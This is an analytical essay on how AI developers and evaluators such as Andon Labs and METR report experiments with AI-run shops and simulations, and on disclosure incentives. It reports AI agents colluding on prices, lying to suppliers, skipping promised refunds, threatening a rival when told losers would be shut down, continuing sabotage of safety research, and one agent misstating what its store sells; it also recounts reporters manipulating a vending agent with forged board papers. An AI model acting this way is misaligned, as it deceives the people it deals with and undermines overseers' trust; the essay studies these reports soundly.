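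Anthropic published its post on phase two on 18 December, and Slashdot was discussing the Journal's article the same day. The post covers the newsroom trial in one short paragraph, which says that reporters tested both set-ups "in an adversarial environment we didn't control" and found creative ways to get free stuff. The paragraph leaves out the loss, the PlayStation and the forged board papers, but it refers readers to the Journal for the rest.

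The omission still matters because someone who read only Anthropic's post would learn that the newer agents had largely stopped losing money, but not that the same set-up had given away its stock within two weeks of meeting new customers. The post opens with the improvement in phase two, and its profit chart combines the shops in San Francisco, New York and London. The newsroom isn't on Anthropic's list of locations, so the chart probably excludes the newsroom's loss.

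The companies didn't control the customers or what Stern wrote, but they controlled most of the rest. Anthropic chose the newspaper and the model, and Andon Labs built the machine, installed it and switched it off at the end. Stern could read the private chat between the two agents, which is more than most outsiders have seen, but she had to rely on the companies' explanation of what caused the failure.

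Anthropic also had a flattering description ready for the failure. Graham called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen" and treated everything that broke as something to fix. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen. Anthropic had seen its own employees do similar things for months. If it expected the machine to fail, it gave up little by inviting the press and gained attention for a project that its employees had begun to find normal. It still took a risk, because it couldn't know how far the reporters would go or what Stern would think of it.

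### A reporter with access

Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker profile of Anthropic, published in February 2026, reports three facts about the office shop that Anthropic's two posts leave out: the 17% fall in net worth in one day, Backlund's attempt to talk the agent out of its imagined phone call, and the ban on most branded merchandise.

None of these details is scandalous. The 17% figure gives the size of a loss that Anthropic had shown only as a drop on a chart. Anthropic's staff may not have thought to mention the merchandise ban because to them it was just a rule at work, and an outsider is more likely to notice this kind of background.

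Even with access, Lewis-Kraus was writing about ten months after the events, and the figures and messages presumably came from the two companies, so the profile doesn't replace the missing accounts.

### The store in San Francisco

No AI developer hosts Andon Market, although its agent, Luna, runs on Claude. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had $100,000 to spend, internet access and a company card, with instructions to set up a shop and run it profitably. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras.

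Visitors were unimpressed from the start. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times article that appears in The Star, describes empty front windows, no price tags and far too many candles. The store, Andon Market, advertises on its home page that it appeared on the front page of The New York Times, and includes the article's headline but leaves out the criticism.

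In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months and the founders called that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right. Sources reports that Luna had spent about $13,000 by late April. In September a reporter for the local news site SFGATE, whom Slashdot quotes, found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left and that revenue was far below what the AI's tokens cost. The reporter could get the sales figures without a source inside the company because monitors in the shop show them to the dollar.

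Andon Labs admits that the store and the café lose money. In its September post on Pion, the platform it has opened to outsiders, it attributes the losses to high rent and staff wages and expects both businesses to become profitable, according to a Japanese summary, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). SFGATE's detail about tokens makes that explanation incomplete. If the tokens alone cost more than the store takes in, Luna would lose money even without rent or wages.

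It is also unclear whether the $40,000 includes rent and wages. The hours on the store's home page add up to 56 a week. One clerk at a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour would cost $1,400 a week, or about $31,000 over 22 weeks. That would leave around $9,000, plus the small revenue, for rent, stock, fittings and tokens. Luna had already spent more than that by late April. The balance on the monitors probably leaves out the rent, the wages or both, in which case the true loss is larger.

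Andon Labs causes some of this loss by putting research ahead of sales. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell the SFGATE reporter an Olipop soda, so the reporter had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, which replied that the store didn't sell lollipops. Alex Heath, who writes Sources, says the call isn't technically necessary and that Andon Labs wants people to experience paying an AI. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the store lead says, "We're not pushing sales." The store is therefore a poor test of how much money an agent could make if its owners cared mainly about profit.

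Accounts of how much Luna decides differ sharply. SFGATE's reporter wrote that people have to rubber-stamp every decision. *On Running a Real Business*, an archived post by Luna from the store's website, states that most decisions happen without human input and lists orders and schedule changes that no one approved first. Andon Labs may have tightened the rules between the two accounts. But Luna is an unreliable source. Moneywise reports that Luna explained in an interview with NBC News why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then emailed within minutes to admit that the store sells no tea.

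A store clerk gave IEEE Spectrum a third version, which Slashdot also quotes. He said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to look for something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and keeps sending him requests to remove it. Of the three, he is probably the best placed to know who does the daily work, though he may not see the ordering and emails.

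### How Luna treats its staff

Employees and visiting reporters gave details about Luna as a boss. A clerk told Heath that Luna had interviewed her by phone and revealed only towards the end of the call that it was an AI, which she found jarring. Moneywise reports that Luna saw through the cameras that an employee was using a smartphone during a quiet period, and changed the staff handbook in response. SFist, the site Barmann writes for, accused Luna in an April headline of paying female employees less. With so few employees, a pay gap could have many causes. The clerk in IEEE Spectrum's article called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

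The best-known episode is the dismissal of an employee in August 2026, and the account of it comes mostly from Andon Labs. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training without taking contractual action. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

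TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises an article in The Decoder, adds that Luna's handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and for dismissal if the lateness continued. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift when the employee worked alone, the store opened 68 minutes late. TechFeed is not a very careful source, since it dates the store's opening to 2025. It also names the model as Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan gives Sonnet 4.6, so it isn't certain which model made the recommendation.

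Andon Labs announced on social media that "an AI boss has fired a human employee", apparently for the first time. Its longer write-up was more modest. Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* quotes the company's admission that Luna, the AI boss, "needed a nudge". Pirate Wires reporters also visited the store, where a remaining employee confirmed the dismissal. Barmann thought the people behind the project had more or less led Luna to the decision.

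That seems right. It isn't surprising that an agent recommends dismissal when someone reminds it of a rule that calls for dismissal and asks whether the employee is still suitable. The months before the reminder are better evidence, because they show what Luna did without one. Stan quotes Petersson drawing a similar conclusion, that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. But Petersson also told Inc. magazine, as Barmann reports, that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless". Luna's behaviour doesn't support that warning, which is about later models.

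Journalists could show that the announcement was overstated because Andon Labs had published an account of its own intervention. Neither company has consistently published such accounts for the office shop, so readers know that staff often helped but rarely know what they said. Most details about the employee's conduct still come from Andon Labs, which was the legal employer and had an interest in showing that the dismissal was fair.

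### The café in Stockholm

Mona, the agent at the café, runs on Google's Gemini. *The barista is human* (2026), an Associated Press report from May carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, puts sales at more than $5,700 since mid-April, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. The AP also interviewed Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs. In Landymore's retelling, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), Mona had arranged electricity, internet and an outdoor seating permit, but had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Petersson suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's context window, so it could no longer take them into account.

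Set-up costs were a reasonable excuse for the café's loss in May, but they are a weaker one now. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens, a recurring expense, cost at least as much as the café takes in.

The number of customers fell steeply. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day early on. Sales of $5,700 over two weeks come to about $400 a day, or roughly $5 to $8 per customer. If people still spend that much per purchase, ten purchases bring in at most about $80. The early figures were a poor guide to the café's prospects because many of the first customers had come to see an AI.

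Headlines about the café conflict. Less than a month after the opening, the headline of Landymore's article described the AI as "inexorably" driving the café out of business. A headline on PYMNTS, a payments news site, described business as having "boomed". The café was still open six months later and still losing money. Official-looking sources can be unreliable too. In the OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the AI-generated summary reports that no direct harm has occurred, but the explanation below it claims that the system has "directly led to violations" of labour rights.

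A visit can reveal smaller things that a company might not think to report. When the reporter for *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) picked up the handset customers are supposed to use to talk to Mona, nothing happened, and an employee had to relay the questions. The reporter also learned that a woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the register and the technical side, but rarely comes by. This is one of the few published clues to how much human help these agents get.

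### Results without a story

Andon Labs has also begun to publish results in a form that leaves less room for storytelling. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit with real customers. The page links to each business's website and shows its number of sales and its profit or loss. In early December 2026 it listed fifteen businesses, five for each of three developers' models. All fifteen had lost money:

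| Developer of the model | Sales | Combined loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | $1,013 | $95 and $503 |
| OpenAI | 0 | $447 | $18 and $254 |
| Google | 1 | $1,282 | $130 and $311 |

The businesses that sold nothing appear beside Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk, the two Claude businesses with four sales each, so nobody had to choose which ones made good anecdotes. If Anthropic had reported its office shops this way, with a line for each machine, readers could have seen whether New York and London did better than San Francisco.

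At this stage, though, the losses mostly measure how much each agent spent. OpenAI's models lost the least without selling anything, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten every business on the list. The totals also don't show what Andon Labs counts as a cost, how often a person helped, or whether Andon Labs left other businesses off the page. A reader would need to know these things before treating the results as a ranking.

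### What outsiders added, and what they left out

The clearest additions to Anthropic's account are the newsroom's loss, the forged board papers, the missing guardrails, the 17% drop in net worth and the merchandise ban. Anthropic could have reported all of them but didn't. Not all of them make the company look worse. The missing guardrails partly excuse the agent's gullibility, so self-interest can't be the only reason Anthropic left things out. It may also have wanted to keep the post readable.

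Journalists' best additions to the accounts of the store and the café were comparisons and first-hand experience. They compared token costs with revenue and reported the job interview in which Luna was slow to identify itself, the broken handset, and the clerk's view of who really runs the shop. But Andon Labs' staff volunteered some of the most awkward facts, including the explanation for the gloves and the reminder that led to the dismissal. An evaluator can evidently be candid about its own projects, and Andon Labs also had fewer people to ask for permission.

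Journalists have their own reasons to prefer one story to another. The Journal hosted its machine, its staff were the customers, and it published the report, the same overlap as at Anthropic. But it had the opposite incentive, because a machine that sold snacks at a fair price without incident would have made a dull article. Long's 140 messages and forged minutes show what a determined person can do to such an agent, but not what happens in an ordinary office.

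Retellings exaggerated the story further. In *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Wilkins wrote in Futurism that the Journal had used Anthropic's most advanced model. But the agent that bought the PlayStation and the fish ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nine months old, and even the second version used Sonnet 4.5 rather than the newer Opus 4.5.

The press coverage also leaves some of the same gaps as the companies' reports. Stern's article describes the fish, the wine and the Soviet vending machine, but it doesn't include a count of how often a person had to step in. She was unusually well placed to keep one, because she stocked the machine herself and could read the agents' private chat.

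## Does depending on developers bend what an evaluator publishes?

Andon Labs' main business is testing models before their release, according to Sources, and its customers are the companies that make the models. In August 2025, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, asked Backlund whether the company would make its money on candy bars. Backlund said it worked with the AI labs to help them understand how their models behave in the real world. He thought it might one day spin off a profitable AI-run business, but he didn't want that to distract from the long-term goal.

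An evaluator such as Andon Labs depends on developers for money and for access to models before release, which only developers can grant. Without early access, the evaluator can still test a model once it is on sale, but most of the launch coverage will already be out. Neither Andon Labs nor any developer has published the price of the tests, so outsiders can't tell how much losing one customer would hurt the company financially.

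### What the founders have said

Labenz raised the problem using the example of Apollo Research, an evaluator that tests models for deception. OpenAI has included some of Apollo's less flattering results in its system cards. Labenz imagined Apollo's staff wondering how hard to push for the wording they believed was true, and whether OpenAI would invite them back if they did.

Petersson agreed that this was tricky and gave his own company, Andon Labs, as an example. He said that appearing at xAI's launch of Grok 4 had been great for the company, and that his team had run the test as usual and fabricated nothing. Grok had come first. When he asked himself whether xAI would have invited them if Grok had come fourth, he answered, "Don't know. Probably not." He wasn't sure what this did "to our subconsciousness", but thought it was "probably maybe concerning".

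An evaluator can help a customer without falsifying anything, because test design involves many choices that reasonable people could make either way. In February 2025, for example, Andon Labs ranked the models on Vending-Bench by their average result. It later ranked them by their worst run, because it cared more about how badly a model could fail. On the new leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 ranked below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although o3 had a much higher average. The reason for the switch is sensible, and nothing suggests that Andon Labs made it to please anyone. But when two rankings are both sensible, a team that hopes a developer will invite it back might, without realizing it, lean slightly toward the one that favors that developer.

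In advice to people who want to work with AI companies, Backlund told Latent Space that a good test separates the models and ranks the more advanced ones higher. If someone publishes such a test and it gets some attention, he said, a lab will probably be interested. This is a fair way to check a test, since newer models usually should do better, but it also gives an evaluator a commercial reason to doubt any test on which a developer's latest model does badly.

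Labenz suggested that Andon Labs could depend less on developers by working with companies that make payment or memory tools for agents. Petersson could see how to swap such tools in and out of an experiment, but said the company had so far concentrated on measuring frontier models. Having more customers would make losing any one of them less serious, but it wouldn't remove the conflict. Labenz expected the toolmakers to want independent proof that they were the best, and one that ranked fourth would have little use for the result.

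### How publicising only the winner distorts a score

Petersson's example also involves a statistical problem, which arises even if the evaluator is perfectly honest. Suppose four models are equally good, and each would average $5,000 over a very large number of runs. The evaluator can afford only a few runs, so luck moves each model's score up or down. Assume that the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1,000. On average, the leaderboard will then look like this:

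| Place | Expected score | Difference from the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $6,030 | +$1,030 |
| 2nd | $5,300 | +$300 |
| 3rd | $4,700 | −$300 |
| 4th | $3,970 | −$1,030 |

The evaluator has reported all four scores accurately. But if only the winning model's developer presents its score at a launch, the audience sees a score that is, on average, about one standard deviation too high. If the evaluator retested the unchanged model, its expected score would be $5,000. The average exaggeration grows with the number of equal models competing, from about $560 with two to about $1,540 with ten.

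Luck matters less when one model is much better than the others, since that model would win anyway. It probably played only a small part in Grok 4's score. Labenz noted that Grok had made about four times as much money as the human player, and the extra simulated days in its runs explain much more of that lead than luck does. Andon Labs has since removed this advantage by making Vending-Bench 2 last one simulated year for every model.

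Andon Labs had also put the whole leaderboard on its website, including the models that lost. xAI chose which tests to show at its launch. The problem is worse because developers can choose from dozens of benchmarks. If four equally good models compete on twenty benchmarks, each will win about five, and all four developers can announce about five first places at launch. This selective disclosure gives readers a misleading sample, even though every published result is accurate.

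### Would a standard make silence costly?

Petersson's solution is for Andon Labs' test to become a standard. If a developer then leaves out its result, he said, that "sticks out more than if they do report it". Until then, he added, the conflict is "definitely a problem".

Economists have studied this idea for decades. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed how sceptical buyers can push sellers into revealing even poor results. In a version with AI developers, each developer has a test result between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A developer can publish its result or keep quiet, but it can't lie, and readers know that every developer has a result. The argument then runs as follows:

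1. Readers at first assume that a silent developer is average, with a result of 0.5. Every developer with a better result gains by publishing it.
2. The developers that are still silent now have results between 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Readers lower their estimate to 0.25, so everyone above that gains by publishing.
3. The remaining results average 0.125, and more developers publish. After five rounds only those with results below about 0.03 are still silent.

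Economists call this process unravelling. In the end, every developer except the worst gains by disclosing, so no law has to require it, and readers know that a developer that stays silent is the worst.

Vending-Bench fits these assumptions fairly well. Once a model is on sale, Andon Labs can test it without the developer's help, so a developer can't expect to keep a bad score secret. Anthropic's conduct in June 2026 is consistent with this. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a blog post of 9 June, reported that the new Claude Fable 5 made less money than the older Claude Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated the same day, includes a section on Vending-Bench, which a developer that reported the benchmark only when its models came out ahead would have dropped. Two days later, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which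 it said Fable 5 had done best.

The weakness of the remedy is that the standard result is a sum of money, which a developer can publish without mentioning how the model earned it. Labenz had asked whether Andon Labs' appearance at the Grok 4 launch gave xAI cover for its poor safety record. Petersson replied that he would understand the complaint if Andon Labs had presented Vending-Bench as proof that a model was safe to release, which it hadn't. That is a reasonable defence of the appearance, but it also means that a developer could meet the standard in full and still disclose nothing about safety.

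Pressure to publish also depends on people caring when a result is missing. Labenz saw no sign that xAI would face consequences for leaving out its safety results when it launched Grok 4.

### When readers can't tell who has a result

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early because readers often don't know whether a silent firm has a result. A firm with a bad result can then stay silent, and readers may mistake it for one that never ran the test.

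Suppose again that values range evenly from 0 to 1, but that half of all firms are untested and can't prove it. Out of 100 firms, 50 have a result. The process starts as before:

1. Readers assume that a silent firm is worth 0.5, so the 25 tested firms below 0.5 keep quiet. There are now 75 silent firms. The 50 untested ones average 0.5 and the 25 that are hiding a result average 0.25.
2. Together the 75 average about 0.417. Readers lower their estimate to that, and the tested firms between 0.417 and 0.5 publish.
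3. The average of the silent group now falls only to about 0.414, because the untested firms hold it up. Almost no one else gains by publishing, and the process stops.

The exact stopping point is the cut-off *t* below which tested firms keep quiet. The silent group then has an average value of (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*). A firm exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this average must equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and *t* is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. About 41% of the tested firms therefore never publish, even though the readers make no mistakes.

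The cut-off depends on how many firms are untested:

| Untested firms | Tested firms stay silent below | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 68 in 100 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29 in 100 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5 in 100 |

With 90% untested, silence costs a firm almost nothing. Readers value a silent firm at 0.49, when the average for all firms is 0.5.

Field experiments are much closer to the bottom row than to Grossman and Milgrom's market. As far as outsiders can tell, most developers have never run one. xAI and OpenAI have Andon Labs machines, but outsiders don't know whether either company has analysed the agent's chats or accounts. If nobody has studied the records, the company has no result to hide and counts as untested in Dye's sense. The lack of a report from xAI or OpenAI is therefore only slight evidence that something went wrong.

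A shop also produces many results, so a developer can publish only some of them. It can show a chart of profits and leave out the hours of supervision. Readers may not think to ask whether anything is missing.

Real readers may also be less sceptical than the theory assumes. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments published in 2021. One participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another participant, the receiver, or show nothing. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed high, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. Everyone knew that the sender had a number, so by the unravelling argument a receiver who saw nothing should have guessed 1. Senders showed the high numbers and often hid the low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing, so senders earned more by hiding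 a low number. On average, the senders had predicted the receivers' guesses accurately.

Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been. Readers of reports about AI shops don't get that feedback. If a developer never publishes its results, readers never find out what its agent did, so they can't learn that they judged the agent too generously. Readers have a better chance of learning this with a well-known benchmark, because someone else can test the model later and show what the developer left out.

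### What Andon Labs has published about Claude

Since February 2026, Andon Labs has repeatedly reported that Claude models lie and fix prices in its simulations, even though Anthropic was an early customer and gave the company its first shop. This suggests that commercial dependence does not strongly shape what Andon Labs publishes.

The first of these reports concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Inc. reports that the model ended its simulated year with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs also wrote that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models". It had colluded on prices, exploited a desperate competitor and lied to suppliers about exclusivity. It also promised to pay a customer the $3.50 refund due for a faulty product but never did, reasoning that every dollar mattered.

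Andon Labs usually searches its logs with Claude Code, and had never found anything very interesting in earlier models. This time, Petersson told Latent Space, the search found about ten lies and about a hundred price cartels. He gave these figures from memory. The finding quickly reached other safety researchers, and METR (2026), another evaluator, cited Andon Labs' post in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work.

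Later Claude models had mixed results:

| Model | Published | Money | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Much less than Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often; no other deception found |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Less than Opus 4.7 | Started every cartel in its group; lied to a supplier |
| Opus 5 | By early August 2026 | Highest average balance, $11,182 | Broke 11 agreements; invented supplier bids |

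The first row comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which is favorable to Anthropic on ethics but unfavorable on ability. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Andon Labs also included a caveat about the ethics result that an evaluator trying to flatter Anthropic could easily have left out. When the model refused to act unethically, its reasoning seemed to show fear of punishment more than moral objections, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about honesty and integrity.

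The post on Fable 5 is more critical. The model wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In a separate set of simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because with so few runs a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. Andon Labs warned readers not to read too much into one evaluation. It also found that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but that this explained only part of the difference in collusion.

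The results for Opus 5 also reflected badly on its rivals, though less so. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Sol broke two agreements and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, but cautions that a simulation can't prove the model would do the same in a live business.

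These reports are strong evidence that Andon Labs does not simply protect Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it is free of commercial pressure, because its customers compete with one another. A finding that embarrasses Anthropic can please OpenAI, as when Sam Altman reposted the results for GPT-5.5. Startling results also bring publicity, which Backlund recommends as a way to attract labs. A finding that made every developer look bad, or that one of them was desperate to suppress, would be a harder test of Andon Labs' independence.

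Anthropic may also be an unusually easy customer to criticise. Petersson told Sources that when Andon Labs published its findings about Claude, people at Anthropic "really took it seriously and wanted to fix it". As a supplier, he has reason to speak well of a customer, but later events partly support him. The next model after Opus 4.7 behaved better. According to Novak, Anthropic had removed training in business skills, which suggests that it accepted worse performance in the process. But Fable 5 partly returned to the old behaviour within two weeks of Andon Labs' favourable post.

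### What Anthropic printed about Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Andon Labs' findings their own section, about a page long, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Latent Space, no other outside evaluator got one.

Anthropic recalls that Andon Labs' tests of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced "somewhat concerning observations", which it cited in earlier system cards. It says these tests took place entirely in simulation and shouldn't be confused with Project Vend. For the new test, an earlier version of Mythos Preview competed against the two older models in Vending-Bench Arena, where each agent runs its own machine at the same location. According to the agents' instructions, which Anthropic prints, only the most profitable agent would continue operating after a year and the others "will be shut down".

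Andon Labs found the earlier version "substantially more aggressive" than either of its competitors. It turned one of them into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery that the supplier hadn't billed it for. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were already more aggressive than earlier Claude models, and that this version seemed even more so.

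Anthropic calls Andon Labs' assessment "a valuable primary source of evidence" because its own long-running tests of several competing agents were still limited. It regrets that it could not give Andon Labs the final model to test. In other internal tests, the final model was somewhat better on traits related to helping others, and Anthropic expected at least a modest improvement in the simulation too.

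Anthropic disclosed an unfavourable result here, saying plainly that the behaviour was getting worse and that the company lacked good tests of its own. It also helped readers by printing the instructions, which show that the agents were under heavy pressure to win. It hasn't printed the instructions given to Seymour Cash, the "CEO" of its office shop.

In this section, Anthropic doesn't say how many times Andon Labs ran the simulation or how many runs included threats. It does give rates for another outside test in the next section of the same card. When testers placed the model in the middle of an attempt to undermine AI safety research, an early version continued it in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Similar figures for the simulated shops would have shown whether the model regularly threatened to cut off supplies or did so only once.

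Andon Labs couldn't supply the missing figures because it had approval to repeat only what was in the card. Petersson joked to Latent Space that the company's posts about Mythos were its "lowest effort tweets ever", since it could only share a screenshot. A developer can therefore publish a damaging finding and still decide how much anyone learns about it. The reassurance about the final model also depends on Anthropic's word, and on tests that Anthropic says generally didn't combine several agents with long runs.

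Andon Labs was much freer to publish its findings on Fable 5. It released its own post on the same date as the system card, with the number of runs and extracts from the model's reasoning. The simulations would have been hard to run and analyse in a day, so the company almost certainly had early access and permission to publish at launch. The restriction on Mythos Preview was evidently not a permanent rule for all of its work with Anthropic.

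### From simulated shops to real ones

An evaluator's candour about simulations is only partial evidence that it is candid about experiments in developers' offices. Unlike a report on a simulation, a report on an office experiment could embarrass the developer's employees or reveal their private messages. Andon Labs can also repeat a simulation on its own, but it needs the host's cooperation to repeat a shop experiment in an office, because the host owns the premises and can end the experiment.

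In August 2025, Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs planned to report periodically on misbehaviour in its real deployments. People at AI safety organisations had told the company that this was probably the most useful thing it could do in the short term. Its safety report came out later that month. No second report on the office machines appears to have followed, though the company published at least three posts between February and June 2026 on how Claude models behaved in simulation.

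Practical reasons might account for this. Andon Labs has a reason to rerun the simulation whenever a new model comes out, and the results are easy to compare. Office records are messier, and the company was also opening a store and a café. But the store and café were real deployments too, and the company has been open about them, including Luna's lapses as a manager. Luna runs on Claude, so Andon Labs is evidently willing to criticise a customer's model even in the real world. It has been most reserved about what happens on a customer's premises.

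That reserve matters more now than in 2025. Anthropic's last report on its office shop covers agents up to Sonnet 4.5, the model that wrote about integrity in the simulation. Those agents' main fault was giving too much away. Petersson says the worrying behaviour began with Opus 4.6 and also appeared in Sonnet 4.6. By spring 2026 the shop's agent was running on the latest Sonnet model, but neither company has said whether it began promising refunds it didn't pay. The real shop might well be free of this, since nobody there threatens to shut down the less profitable agents, but the companies could check their chat logs to find out.

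If Andon Labs withholds information to protect paying customers, it would presumably be more open about hosts that don't buy its tests. Some hosts in the August report were only "AI-adjacent" companies that may never have paid for a test, and Andon Labs left out their names too. This is weak evidence that it was using ordinary discretion about clients rather than giving developers special treatment.

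## What publication terms would make these reports more reliable?

Neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic has published the terms of their work together. Some other evaluators have published parts of their agreements with developers, and medical researchers have decades of experience with companies that pay for tests of their own products. Developers and evaluators could borrow terms from both for an office shop experiment, although it is much looser than a safety assessment or a drug trial.

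### What METR may publish

METR, the non-profit evaluator that cited Andon Labs' findings on Opus 4.6, studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It has been unusually open about its terms, which have changed a lot since 2025.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR disclosed these terms in the report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in a forum comment: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that the redactions hadn't changed the report's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

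According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. That confidence therefore depended partly on statements that readers couldn't fully check.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine whether AI agents inside those companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments. But each company could remove non-public information about itself, and could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

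METR also described how its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and was slow to object to redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Any evaluator that hopes to be invited back will probably make similar choices, but few list them, and Andon Labs doesn't appear to have.

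Sensible security measures make it almost impossible for outsiders to detect when a company drops out without announcing it. When METR works on an unreleased model, for example, only the researchers directly involved know which developer it is working with, and they use codenames (METR, 2026).

The terms have not improved in a straight line:

| METR's work | Published | Developer's power over the text |
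|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Pilot with four developers | 2026 | No approval; redactions and silent exit allowed |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment | 20 October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic | 5 November 2026 | No veto; redactions allowed |

The October review began under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed while the company reviewed the text. That is reassuring about this review. But when a developer can veto publication, the public sees only the reviews it allows, so a review published intact is little evidence about whether others were blocked.

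### Conclusions without the evidence

The current terms date from 15 October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information on the architecture of Anthropic's models as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

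The first results came three weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this conclusion even though Anthropic probably didn't welcome it.

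METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also described Anthropic's right to redact as covering "any non-public information", which sounds broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. Those categories may be wide enough to include almost everything, or this assessment may have had slightly different terms.

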